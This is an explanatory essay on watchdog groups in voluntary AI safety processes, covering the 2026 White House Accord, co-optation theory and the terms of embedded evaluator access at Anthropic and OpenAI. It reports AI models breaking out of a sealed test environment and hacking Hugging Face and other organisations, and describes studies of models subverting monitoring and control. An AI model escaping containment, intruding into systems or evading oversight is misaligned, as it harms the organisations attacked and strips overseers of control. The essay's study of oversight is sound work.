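# Watchdog groups in voluntary AI safety processes: co-optation, splits and developer accountability

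## Voluntary AI safety processes and the groups that take part

Voluntary AI safety processes are pledges, reviews, codes and forums that AI companies have no legal duty to join. Most concern developers, the companies that build the most advanced models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Governments have sponsored several of these processes since 2023, and non-governmental groups have taken part by testing models, advising officials or commenting on draft rules. Many of these groups are also watchdogs, which examine or criticise the conduct of developers and governments on the public's behalf. They therefore work with companies they also criticise, as human rights groups did in earlier voluntary schemes for clothing factories, diamonds and internet companies.

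### Why outsiders depend on developers

Anyone can test a released chatbot by typing into it, but developers withhold most of what a safety review needs. This includes unreleased models, versions with the safeguards switched off for testing, records of how they trained each model, and logs of what a model did when something went wrong.

Incidents in the summer of 2026 showed how much depends on those logs. On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. Days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack after breaking out of a sealed test environment, according to *AISN #78*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. Anthropic then investigated its own models and found that several had broken into the systems of three organisations, starting in April.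 Some of the organisations that the two companies' models attacked never noticed, PYMNTS reported. When a victim misses an intrusion, the developer's log may be the only record of it. By late September Anthropic and OpenAI were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, according to an Axios report that Common Dreams (2026) relayed, and outsiders had no count of their own to check that figure against.

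Evidence sometimes gets out without the developer's consent. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball cites a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face attack. A lawsuit can also force a company to hand over records. But leaks are unpredictable and lawsuits are slow, so most groups can get evidence regularly only if the developer invites them in.

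That invitation is attractive, and some experts go further and take jobs at AI companies. Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* listed economists and philosophers who had left universities to do so in 2026. An entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the median salary of an American professor in such fields. But Hashim's newsletter suggested that access may tempt people more than money, because the important decisions happen inside the companies.

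### Ways of taking part

Testing is the most direct form of cooperation. An outside body runs experiments on a developer's model, or checks whether the developer's safety practices work, and so sees things that the public cannot. It needs the developer's permission at nearly every step. Access can range from a few weeks with a model before release to embedded evaluation, in which outsiders work inside the company with access to its internal systems. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised embedded evaluation in September 2026.

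Groups can advise officials on AI policy without access to a model, though the officials are free to ignore the advice. In July 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris met consumer protection, labour and civil rights leaders to discuss the risks of AI, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). In October 2026 President Trump set up a federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which is to consult public interest groups, religious organisations and companies and report within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

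A group that helps draft rules influences the text that others will later use to judge a developer. Independent experts wrote the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, and civil society groups commented on successive drafts. A group that helps with drafting can get a specific sentence into the text, which is more than most advisers achieve, but its name also lends some credibility to the rest.

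### Kinds of group

Evaluators are outside organizations that test models or safety practices. METR, in California, measures the length and difficulty of the tasks AI systems can complete on their own. Apollo Research, in London, looks for signs that models deceive the people who oversee them, and Transluce builds tools for studying how models behave. Digital rights groups come from an older tradition. Access Now, for example, defends people against surveillance, censorship and internet shutdowns, and treats AI as another technology that states and companies can use against the public.

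Campaign groups work mainly through public pressure, lobbying or litigation, and some want AI development slowed or stopped. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) described Team Human, a recent effort, as a public movement demanding an international agreement to slow AI down. Other campaigners have narrower aims. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a legal non-profit, joined a law firm in suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and Food & Water Action fights the construction of data centres.

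These labels describe what a group does, and one group can do several things. The Center for AI Safety publishes research and a newsletter that explains AI to lay readers. It also backs Team Human, which began on 3 October 2026 when online video creators asked their followers to sign a call for a global slowdown. In its publicity, the center said the creators had more than 300 million subscribers combined, a figure that must count many people more than once, and promised to deliver the signatures to legislators. People who know the center only through its newsletter could have a quite different idea of its purpose from those who know it only through the petition.

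### From the 2023 commitments to 2026

The first large voluntary process in the United States began on 21 July 2023, when the Biden administration announced commitments from Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection. Eight more companies joined that September. The commitments included internal and external red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm. Fortune (2023) reported that some of the commitments called for third-party oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

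Two clauses in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) narrowed the promise further. Commitments that mentioned particular models covered only generative models more powerful overall than the best one the company had already produced, which excluded the systems then on the market. The companies also intended the commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues. Congress has passed no such law, and the companies have kept their promises unevenly.

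In May 2024, sixteen companies from several countries made voluntary safety commitments at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments. Each agreed to publish a safety framework stating what level of risk it would regard as intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. The companies also agreed to explain how, if at all, they involved civil society and other outsiders in assessing those risks, so a company could meet this commitment by saying that it did not involve them.

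By 2026, the word "voluntary" was being used loosely. In June, Trump ordered a voluntary system under which the government would examine frontier models (the most capable ones) before their public release. Within weeks, the White House had told OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, and Hashim concluded that the country now effectively had a licensing regime. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that officials met the leading companies in August to clear up the confusion. The government has not published the rules, which makes it hard for watchdog groups to hold anyone to them.

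### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Alarm over the summer's incidents grew in September. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that developers should slow down until safeguards caught up, and called for mandatory transparency and third-party audits. On 29 September Trump gave a lunch for nearly two dozen technology executives and afterwards posted a one-page document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general.)

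Six executives signed the accord with Trump: Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Elon Musk for xAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia. No evaluator or other watchdog signed. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended without signing, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies had joined the 2023 commitments.

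The core of the Accord is a set of four layers of control, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quoted at length:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and are supposed to stop models from hacking into other systems.
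2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports of the internal and external reviewers and sees that the company acts on them.

The third layer matters most for watchdogs because it offers outside testers a recognised role. However, auditors only check whether a company's controls do what the company intended, not whether the controls are good enough or the model is safe. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly and write the standards themselves, whereas in financial auditing, the usual comparison, the accounting rules come from outside the firm.

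The National Law Review pointed out that the Accord names no auditors and sets no rules on their qualifications, independence or methods. It carries no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. Companies do not have to publish what the auditors find, so the public may have to rely on a company's own statement that it passed.

A former official of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which negotiates binding security agreements with companies, criticized the pact's wording in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The critic observed that the signatories only "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers, which nobody could ever prove a company had broken, and judged the text less detailed than the 2023 commitments. This reading is a little severe, because the closing lines do state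 that each company is committed to the controls and audits, although they give no date or measure.

The signatories added some deadlines later, when they met Trump's AI task force on 3 December. They agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They would also "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the January date. Outsiders can at least check whether a company has met a deadline, but the companies still choose the auditor and set their own minimum standards.

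### How critics and supporters received it

The signatories were pleased, though Amodei was more guarded than the others. MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026) reported that Pichai called the Accord "historic and consequential" and Zuckerberg called it "a start". Amodei told reporters that the technology carried very real risks and that ways of dealing with them were still under discussion.

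People who had not signed the Accord praised it less often. In *A 'Morally Binding' White House Accord on AI Safety*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) called it "nonzero Actual Progress", which was about the warmest independent reaction. His case is stronger given the administration's earlier position. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reports that officials had distrusted the leading evaluators because many had ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose supporters often favour slower AI development. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". The National Law Review saw another possible benefit in the Accord's acknowledgement that its steps might one day become law, because a legal duty to have working controls and independent tests could stay useful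 longer than detailed technical rules.

Critics compared the Accord with binding regulation, and by that measure it does badly. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, told the BBC that it lets companies define what counts as safety. Luiza Jarovsky, a specialist in AI governance, noted that it neither defines terms such as "alignment" and "robust internal controls" nor proposes a way to measure them, according to Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. Tom Wheeler complained in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the companies remain free to decide the scope and scale of their own oversight. The Accord's one-page text confirms these points.

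Other objections were about who had taken part. Representative Yvette Clarke complained of "another closed-door meeting", and the psychologist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the industry, read the Accord as an agreement to give the public no voice. Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation a recipe for disaster, a prediction that cannot be checked against the Accord's wording.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who would audit the auditors. She runs an assessment firm that offers accredited AI assurance, so stricter rules on who may audit could well bring her business, but that does not invalidate her question.

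### The dual role

A group has a dual role when it cooperates with a review while publicly demanding stronger oversight of those under review. A clear example is an evaluator that tests a model by agreement with its developer and also urges legislators to make such tests compulsory.

Some similar cases fall outside the definition. The non-profit that sued OpenAI demands accountability from the company but does not take part in a review with it. Desai's firm may one day audit a developer while she argues for tougher standards, but it would do so as a business, not as a watchdog. A professor who joins Anthropic's staff works for the developer, whatever he or she later says in public. The Center for AI Safety is harder to classify. It both researches and campaigns, which is not in itself a dual role, but it would take one on if it also agreed to review a developer's model.

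The Accord makes dual roles more likely because six companies now need outside reviewers, and many people who can do this work also want laws that the companies have not accepted.

The first issue is whether a watchdog with a dual role loses some independence when the developer selects the reviewer and can decline to invite it back. Independence here means being able to choose questions, reach conclusions and publish them without needing the developer's consent or fearing its reprisal.

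Dual roles may also divide the watchdogs from one another. Jeffrey Ladish, an AI safety advocate, responded to the Accord by saying "Self-regulation isn't working." An evaluator that accepts a contract under the Accord's third layer is betting that self-regulation can be improved a little, so the two may find it hard to take a joint public position.

A developer is accountable when it must explain its conduct to a body that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Under the Accord, the only body with all of those powers is a committee of the developer's own board. This raises the question of what the public gains when watchdogs take part, and whether they can make developers accountable to anyone else.

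## What co-optation is, and how it differs from capture and compromise

Critics are likely to accuse a watchdog with a dual role, eventually, of being co-opted by the developer. They use the word for almost any friendly contact with a company, which makes the accusation easy to make and hard to answer. Sociologists have used it more narrowly since the 1940s, though not always in the same sense.

### Selznick and the Tennessee Valley Authority

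The idea of co-optation comes from Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), a study of the Tennessee Valley Authority. Congress set up the authority in 1933, as part of the New Deal, to build dams and bring electricity to the rural South. Local farm institutions distrusted large federal projects, partly because they wanted to protect racial segregation. The authority presented its work as grassroots democracy and brought southern farm organisations into the planning.

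Betz (1964), in *Philip Selznick*, quotes the book's definition of co-optation as "absorbing new elements into the leadership or policy determining structure" of an organisation to avert a threat to its stability or existence. That definition does not require the newcomers to lose. Betz saw the process as fairly benign, a way of keeping an organisation stable while channelling popular feeling into regional development.

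Selznick distinguished formal from informal co-optation. In formal co-optation, an organisation gives outsiders official positions because it needs public acceptance or help running its programmes. The outsiders share responsibility for decisions and appear to have authority, but the organisation keeps the power. Many of the farmers' associations that helped with the Tennessee Valley Authority's fertiliser programme were in this position. In informal co-optation, an organisation gives a real say in policy to people strong enough to block it. It usually does this quietly, because admitting it would damage its claim to act for everyone.

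The Tennessee Valley Authority gave up a great deal through informal co-optation. It relied on the region's agricultural colleges, which had close ties to the better-off farmers of the American Farm Bureau Federation, and by Selznick's account the colleges' influence spread well beyond farming. The authority abandoned its policy of keeping a wide strip of public land around its reservoirs, and its agricultural staff opposed other New Deal agencies that the colleges saw as rivals. In *Participatory Spaces Under Urban Capitalism*, the political scientist Markus Holdo retells the case mainly as a success for the government, in which the potential leaders of local resistance came to "own" the project. But Selznick also showed that the colleges influenced the authority. *New Organizational Leadership* applies that lesson to states and international bodies, which now bring in non-governmental groups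 and private standard-setters to stretch their own resources and may lose leadership to them.

An AI evaluator could fall on either side of Selznick's distinction. If it sits on a developer's advisory panel but has no influence over any release, it has only the appearance of authority. If the developer's customers refuse to buy a model without the evaluator's report, it has some actual power and can insist on changes.

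### What Gamson's challengers won

Selznick wrote from the point of view of the organisation under threat. William Gamson, in *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), examined what the challengers gained. He sampled 53 American groups that had challenged some established power between 1800 and 1945, including trade unions, reformers, socialists and nativists, and recorded two outcomes for each.

One was acceptance, meaning that the group's opponent came to treat it as a legitimate representative of the people it spoke for, for example by consulting it, negotiating with it or giving its members positions. The other was new advantages, meaning that those people got what the group had sought for them. Crossing the two gives four possible results:

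| | New advantages | No new advantages |
|---|---|---|
| **Acceptance** | Full response: 20 groups | Co-optation: 5 groups |
| **No acceptance** | Pre-emption: 6 groups | Collapse: 22 groups |

Co-optation is therefore acceptance without advantages, and it happened to about 9% of the sample. Pre-emption is the reverse, where the opponent grants the demand but refuses to deal with the group that made it. Of the 25 groups that gained acceptance, 20 also won something for their supporters. That is encouraging for groups deciding whether to take part, but it does not prove that taking part helped, since a group strong enough to win recognition was probably strong enough to win other things too.

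Gamson could judge these challenges because they were over, but it is too early to judge the AI evaluators' challenge. The White House Accord's third layer gives evaluators some acceptance, and Congress has not passed the mandatory audits that many of them want. Those evaluators would go under co-optation in the table today, but so would a trade union that had won recognition and was still negotiating its first contract.

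Another weakness of the table is that it would count a group as co-opted if the group gained recognition, fought as hard as before and lost, whereas most people would just say that the group failed.

### Co-optation by stages

Patrick Coy and Timothy Hedeen paid more attention to how a movement changes as it is co-opted. Their 2005 paper, *A Stage Model of Social Movement Co-optation*, follows community mediation in the United States, which began in the late 1970s as an alternative to courts that its supporters found slow, costly and unresponsive. Volunteers helped people settle disputes without a judge. Supporters also cared about social justice and wanted communities to control how they dealt with conflict.

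Over the next 25 years the movement grew closer to the court system. Coy and Hedeen divide this history into four stages, each with several steps. The stages run roughly from early cooperation, through the courts' adoption of the movement's language and techniques, to the absorption of its people and a change in its goals. No one had to sell out, because each step could look sensible to a mediation centre at the time, especially if the alternative was fewer cases and less money.

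Court-connected mediators continued to settle a wide variety of disputes, often well, but the larger political ambition faded. The same could happen to an AI evaluator. Its tests could improve every year, giving its staff good reason to think things were going well, while its original demand, such as a public right to see the results, gradually dropped out of its work.

Coy and Hedeen's model is built from one movement and may not fit others. They suggest only that scholars elsewhere may find it useful "in whole or in part". It also deals with courts, which are public bodies, while Alexa Trumpy's *Subject to Negotiation* (2008) examines campaigns against companies. Trumpy treats co-optation as a company's success in bringing its challengers' interests into line with its own goals. This is a useful description of what a company might want, but we also need to ask Gamson's question, because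 a company and its critics can come to agree after the company has given way.

A developer can give a watchdog money, data and early access to models, but unlike a government, it cannot pass the law the watchdog may be asking for. The most it can do is support the law or stop lobbying against it. A group that has worked with a developer for years can fairly ask whether the developer has done either.

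### Why a powerful organisation might want independent critics

Holdo has argued for several years, including in *Cooptation and non-cooptation* (2019), against the assumption that powerful organisations would always co-opt their critics if they could. Much of the writing on co-optation makes this assumption because violent suppression tends to provoke more protest and concessions can make leaders look weak, so absorbing critics seems to have fewer drawbacks.

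Holdo and Bengtsson argue in *Non-Cooptation as Strategy* that challengers who work with an elite and gain nothing from it stop looking independent, lose their legitimacy and become politically irrelevant. That suits an elite that only wants them out of the way, but it defeats the purpose if the elite wants their approval to carry weight with other people.

Holdo calls the alternative conditional cooperation, in which each side respects the other's interests and outsiders can see that the challenger's support depends on conditions. His main example is Rosario, an Argentine city that let residents decide how to spend some of its scarce money after a financial crisis pushed half the country into poverty. The city's leaders needed to regain people's trust. *Reasons of Power*, his earlier article on this kind of budgeting, gives much of the credit to politicians' interest in keeping participants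 independent. Holdo also cites the American civil rights movement, which worked with a president who mainly wanted to broaden his electoral base.

It is unclear how often things turn out this well. *The Institutionalisation of social movements* (Lima, 2020) describes the risk of co-optation as ever-present when groups cooperate with political elites. Holdo's book reports that the little research comparing frequencies suggests co-optation is quite rare, which fits Gamson's count of five co-opted groups out of 53. *Reasons of Power*, however, starts from research that found governments often co-opted the participants in budget schemes. The rate may vary by setting, and nobody has measured it for AI.

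A powerful organisation can also change its mind. In *Power Games*, Holdo divides its dealings with a movement into a preparatory phase, a phase when the two sides set terms and a phase of confrontation. He argues that the organisation's choice in each phase depends on whether legitimacy seems useful for its goals. A developer might sincerely want a tough reviewer when it announces a review to the press, but want one much less when a damaging report is due the week before a product launch.

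The argument also relies on other people noticing when a group has lost its independence. If nobody notices, the developer benefits from both the group's silence and its credible endorsement. This problem seems more serious here than in a budget meeting that any resident of Rosario could attend, because cooperation with AI developers involves a lot of confidential material.

### A working definition and its neighbours

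In a definition that combines these accounts, co-optation happens when a challenger receives recognition or a role and its challenge weakens without a matching gain in what it sought. The challenge includes both the group's demands and the effort it puts into them. The recognition and the missing gain come from Gamson's account, and the weakening comes from Coy and Hedeen's.

The developer does not have to intend any of this. In 1979 the management writers John Kotter and Leonard Schlesinger advised companies on how to co-opt employees who resisted a change. The company would give one of them a desirable role to gain that person's endorsement, not their advice. Kotter and Schlesinger acknowledged that this was a form of manipulation. But even when a developer really wants a critic's advice, the critic may stop speaking out.

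Capture differs from co-optation, although one can lead to the other. It happens when a body meant to oversee an industry comes to serve that industry's interests. The economist George Stigler made the idea famous in 1971 by arguing that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Co-optation requires a group that first challenged the industry, which a captured regulator may never have done. A co-opted watchdog also doesn't have to act on the developer's behalf, only to stay silent.

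Selznick's informal co-optation is closer to capture than to what most people now mean by co-optation, because the colleges and their allies steered a public body towards their own interests. *Desperately Seeking Selznick* tested a related idea on five years of performance data from 500 organisations and found support for the claim that an organisation's partners can push it towards serving its more advantaged clients. This is some evidence for Selznick's worry, though a partner in a public-service network differs from an industry under regulation.

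An AI evaluator could be co-opted and later captured. It might drop its call for binding rules once it has a role as an auditor, which would be co-optation. Some years later it might approve a developer's controls because the developer wants them approved, which would be capture.

In a compromise, a group gives something up and gets something it wanted in return. It is hard to decide what counts as a matching gain. Promises the developer had already made should not count, nor should benefits to the group itself, such as grants and invitations. Access to models is a harder case because many evaluators have campaigned for it. If access counted as a gain, any evaluator given a role would have succeeded, and none could ever be co-opted. Gamson avoids this problem by counting only gains for the people a challenger represents. For a watchdog, those people are the public, so access counts only to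 the extent that the public benefits, for example through a safer model or new information.

Professionalisation means that paid staff, budgets and formal reports replace volunteers and meetings. The scholar Islah Jad described this happening to women's activism in the Arab world, where groups that relied on personal contact with villagers and refugees gave way to organisations whose directors needed to raise money and write good reports for donors. Funding caused this change, not a deal with an opponent. Professionalisation can make a group lose its radicalism without the group ever meeting a developer. It can also make the group better able to challenge one, for instance by hiring lawyers.

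Honest persuasion, in which evidence or argument changes a group's view, is the hardest of these to separate from co-optation. One test for honest persuasion is whether the group would have changed its position if the same evidence had come from someone who could neither reward nor punish it. If not, the group's relationship with the developer at least partly explains the change.

### Four invented watchdogs

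The definition needs to exclude cases where the evidence alone would have weakened the watchdog's challenge. Suppose a watchdog is campaigning for a developer to withdraw a model because it believes the model helps people make biological weapons. The developer gives the watchdog confidential test results, and the watchdog drops the campaign. Without the exclusion, this would count as co-optation, because the watchdog has received a role, its challenge has weakened and the developer has conceded nothing. But if the tests were sound and the model offers no real help with weapons, it would be dishonest to go on campaigning. Outsiders who cannot see the tests cannot tell whether the evidence alone would have ended the campaign.

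A watchdog that takes a grant from the developer but criticises it as sharply as before has not been co-opted, because its challenge has not weakened. The money may still put its independence at risk. The watchdog's targets are also worth checking, because if it used to attack the developer's safety tests and now attacks only rival companies, its challenge may have weakened a good deal even if it publishes as much as ever.

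Suppose a group wants compulsory audits, published results, a licence for every powerful model and a limit on computing power. It agrees to drop the licence and the limit if the developer stops opposing a law that requires the audits and publication, and the law passes. This is a compromise, and a fairly good one. The law might have passed anyway, in which case the group gave up half its demands for nothing. Other groups might also be furious, perhaps rightly, that it bargained away demands they shared, but that would not make the deal co-optation.

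The last watchdog joins a review and keeps all its demands on its website, but it stops testifying to legislators, writing open letters and returning journalists' calls. If neither the law nor the developer's conduct has improved, this is the clearest case of co-optation among the four. It is also the easiest to miss, because the group's policy papers haven't changed. The group might have an innocent explanation, such as having lost half its staff or pressing the same demands in private. Private pressure still counts, but after a year or two the group should be able to point to something it achieved.

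### Telling persuasion from co-optation

It is hard for outsiders to tell a persuaded watchdog from a co-opted one. Both have spent time with the developer and now ask less of it, and both will probably say that the evidence changed their minds. Nobody can check whether the evidence would have changed their minds without the relationship. Even the group's own staff may not know, because people who value their access can come to find the developer's arguments more convincing without noticing why.

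Some signs help, though each can mislead:

- A persuaded group can usually say what it learned and what would change its mind back. Confidentiality may stop an honest group from explaining itself, and a co-opted group can write a perfectly good explanation.
- The change should match the evidence. Good test results for one model are a reason to stop complaining about that model, not a reason to stop asking for audits of the whole industry. But groups do sometimes draw reasonable general lessons from a single case.
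- A position that softens just before a contract comes up for renewal looks bad. Timing is weak evidence, however, because developers often hand over the data and the contract together.
- Over several years, honest evidence should sometimes make a group harsher. This sign is no use in a short relationship, and it is unfair to a group whose developer really is improving.
- Public effort, such as testimony, letters and press statements, is easy to count. Counting will miss private lobbying and may punish a group for being short of money.
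- A second watchdog with no ties to the developer could examine the same evidence. If it reaches the same view, persuasion becomes much more likely. The developer has to allow this, and may choose a second reader who is likely to agree.
- The group can write down in advance what evidence would make it drop a demand. This is probably the best sign of all, because the group commits itself before it knows what it will see. It fails when the evidence is of a kind that nobody expected, or when the group sets the bar so low that any developer could clear it.

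A rough calculation shows why one suspicious sign is not enough to conclude that a group has been co-opted. Suppose developers co-opt one in five of the groups they give a role, the proportion among Gamson's accepted groups, and a certain sign appears in 80% of the co-opted groups and 30% of the rest (both percentages are invented). Out of 100 groups, the sign would appear in 16 of the 20 co-opted ones and 24 of the other 80. Anyone who accused all 40 would be right about only 16, or 40%. Finding a second sign of equal strength in a group would raise the chance of being right to 64%, but only if the two signs were independent, and they often are not. A grant, for example, may explain both the timing of a change and a fall in public criticism.

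All of these signs are changes in a group that already has a role, so they cannot show whether a developer picked agreeable groups from the start. The political scientist Sonia Alvarez described something like this in Latin America, where governments chose which feminist organisations to consult on policy towards women. Groups that openly criticised the policy had no direct access to the discussion. The organisations the governments consulted may have said what they had always believed. If so, a search for broken promises or softened demands would have found nothing.

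## Independence and the terms of access

Signs of co-optation appear only after a watchdog has taken a role, and some take years to recognize, but the terms of the role exist from the first day. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their offices, and some of those evaluators published the conditions they had accepted. Outsiders can therefore judge part of these evaluators' independence before they report any findings.

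For a group that works inside a company, independence comes down to seven questions:

1. Who pays for the work?
2. Who picks the staff?
3. Who sets the questions?
4. What can the evaluators see?
5. Whom can they speak to?
6. Who controls publication?
7. Who settles disputes?

Several evaluators have already dealt with financial dependence on developers. METR, for example, accepts no compensation for assessing the risks of AI systems, but it does accept access to models and free tokens (the units of text by which developers charge for using a model). A developer that disliked a METR report could still stop inviting METR to assess its models.

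The possibility of losing future access can affect a report even if nobody makes a threat. METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, investigated the Hugging Face attack inside OpenAI's offices. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report, according to Reuters, and no contract clause would have prevented that.

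Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) divide evaluators' access into access to the model, information about it, and time. They argue that evaluators often get too little of each, which makes their results less rigorous, and that the European Union's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. The Hugging Face investigation shows why time matters. OpenAI and the researchers first planned on two days, but the work took six, over three visits. The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data.

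Good access can also come with poor publication rights. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents. The researchers could use internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, though OpenAI had them accompanied on site. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

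### Bargaining over publication

In September Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI agreed that evaluators, which it calls assessors, should have "editorial independence". *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company then published four areas for assessors to test and seven principles for them to follow, including giving the developer time to fix problems before publication.

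Evaluators set out their own minimum conditions the same month, in an open letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI. The signatories want evaluators to control their findings, have broad access to AI companies and be protected from retaliation. The argument was also about conflicts of interest, because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. Under OpenAI's own principles, evaluators should disclose such conflicts, but disclosure does not remove them.

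The AI Evaluator Forum, a body for outside evaluators, has published AEF-1, a standard on the minimum operating conditions for their work. No developer has to meet it. Its more immediate use is in reporting, because evaluators that describe their conditions against a common list cannot easily leave out the embarrassing ones, and readers can compare reviews.

By October the companies and the evaluators were arguing over what "editorial independence" would mean in a contract. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that embedded evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. One proposal would have company employees watch the evaluators work, and another would stop an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at a second at the same time. The same sources said both companies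 were still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October. By 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

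The original story relied on anonymous sources, but the companies' replies confirm much of it. Anthropic acknowledged that it wanted approval rights over some reports. OpenAI denied wanting to approve whole texts, which left open how much it could remove from them. Reuters had also seen an existing contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Technology companies commonly ask for such terms, but the terms are a bigger problem when the confidential information is the evidence that a product is dangerous.

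### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. According to Reuters, it is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but the evaluators may challenge them publicly. The third tier adds employee-like access, with publication rights similar to those in the second.

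METR is in the third tier. Six of its staff have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (the design of the model). Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. If METR thinks a redaction is unjustified, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted text. METR published a report on Anthropic in November.

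Anthropic has also encouraged its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which relayed a TechCrunch report. The company compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. The two are similar in daily access, but Anthropic invited METR and has no legal duty to keep it, while a bank cannot choose or dismiss its inspectors.

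SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and has already published a pilot review of the previous one. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after this review. There are sensible reasons to start small with a new partner, especially on weapons. But SecureBio must get Anthropic's approval for a report that may help Anthropic decide whether to move SecureBio up a tier.

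The third named evaluator, Faculty, is a business, the specialist AI arm of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic said in September that Faculty would be its first embedded evaluator. Faculty's work is to include testing models, attacking them to find weaknesses and assessing whether they behave as intended. In October the two companies were still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report. Accenture also has commercial business with Anthropic, so a harsh report from Faculty might cost its parent company money even if Anthropic didn't edit the report. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that "independence and transparency are critical". Readers would need to know how much Accenture's other business with Anthropic is worth to judge Faculty's independence.

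### OpenAI's November pilot

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Each has its own task and terms.

Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to examine whether models try to subvert the methods developers use to align and control them. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) divides this into four questions: whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

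OpenAI will give Apollo relevant code, data, training results and unfinished versions of models, but only for agreed claims, models and periods. It may withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold data merely because it could make the company look bad, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI also selects the employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names.

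Apollo cannot easily publish what those employees say. It needs either a formal attestation from OpenAI confirming the information or its own independent evidence. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. These terms appear in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which quotes Apollo's statement at length. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can tell readers how the redaction affects its case.

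METR's first task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful actions. METR can set its own priorities within that run and search for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. The two organisations have also agreed in principle on a second review of the monitoring system. As Mother Jones pointed out, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October.

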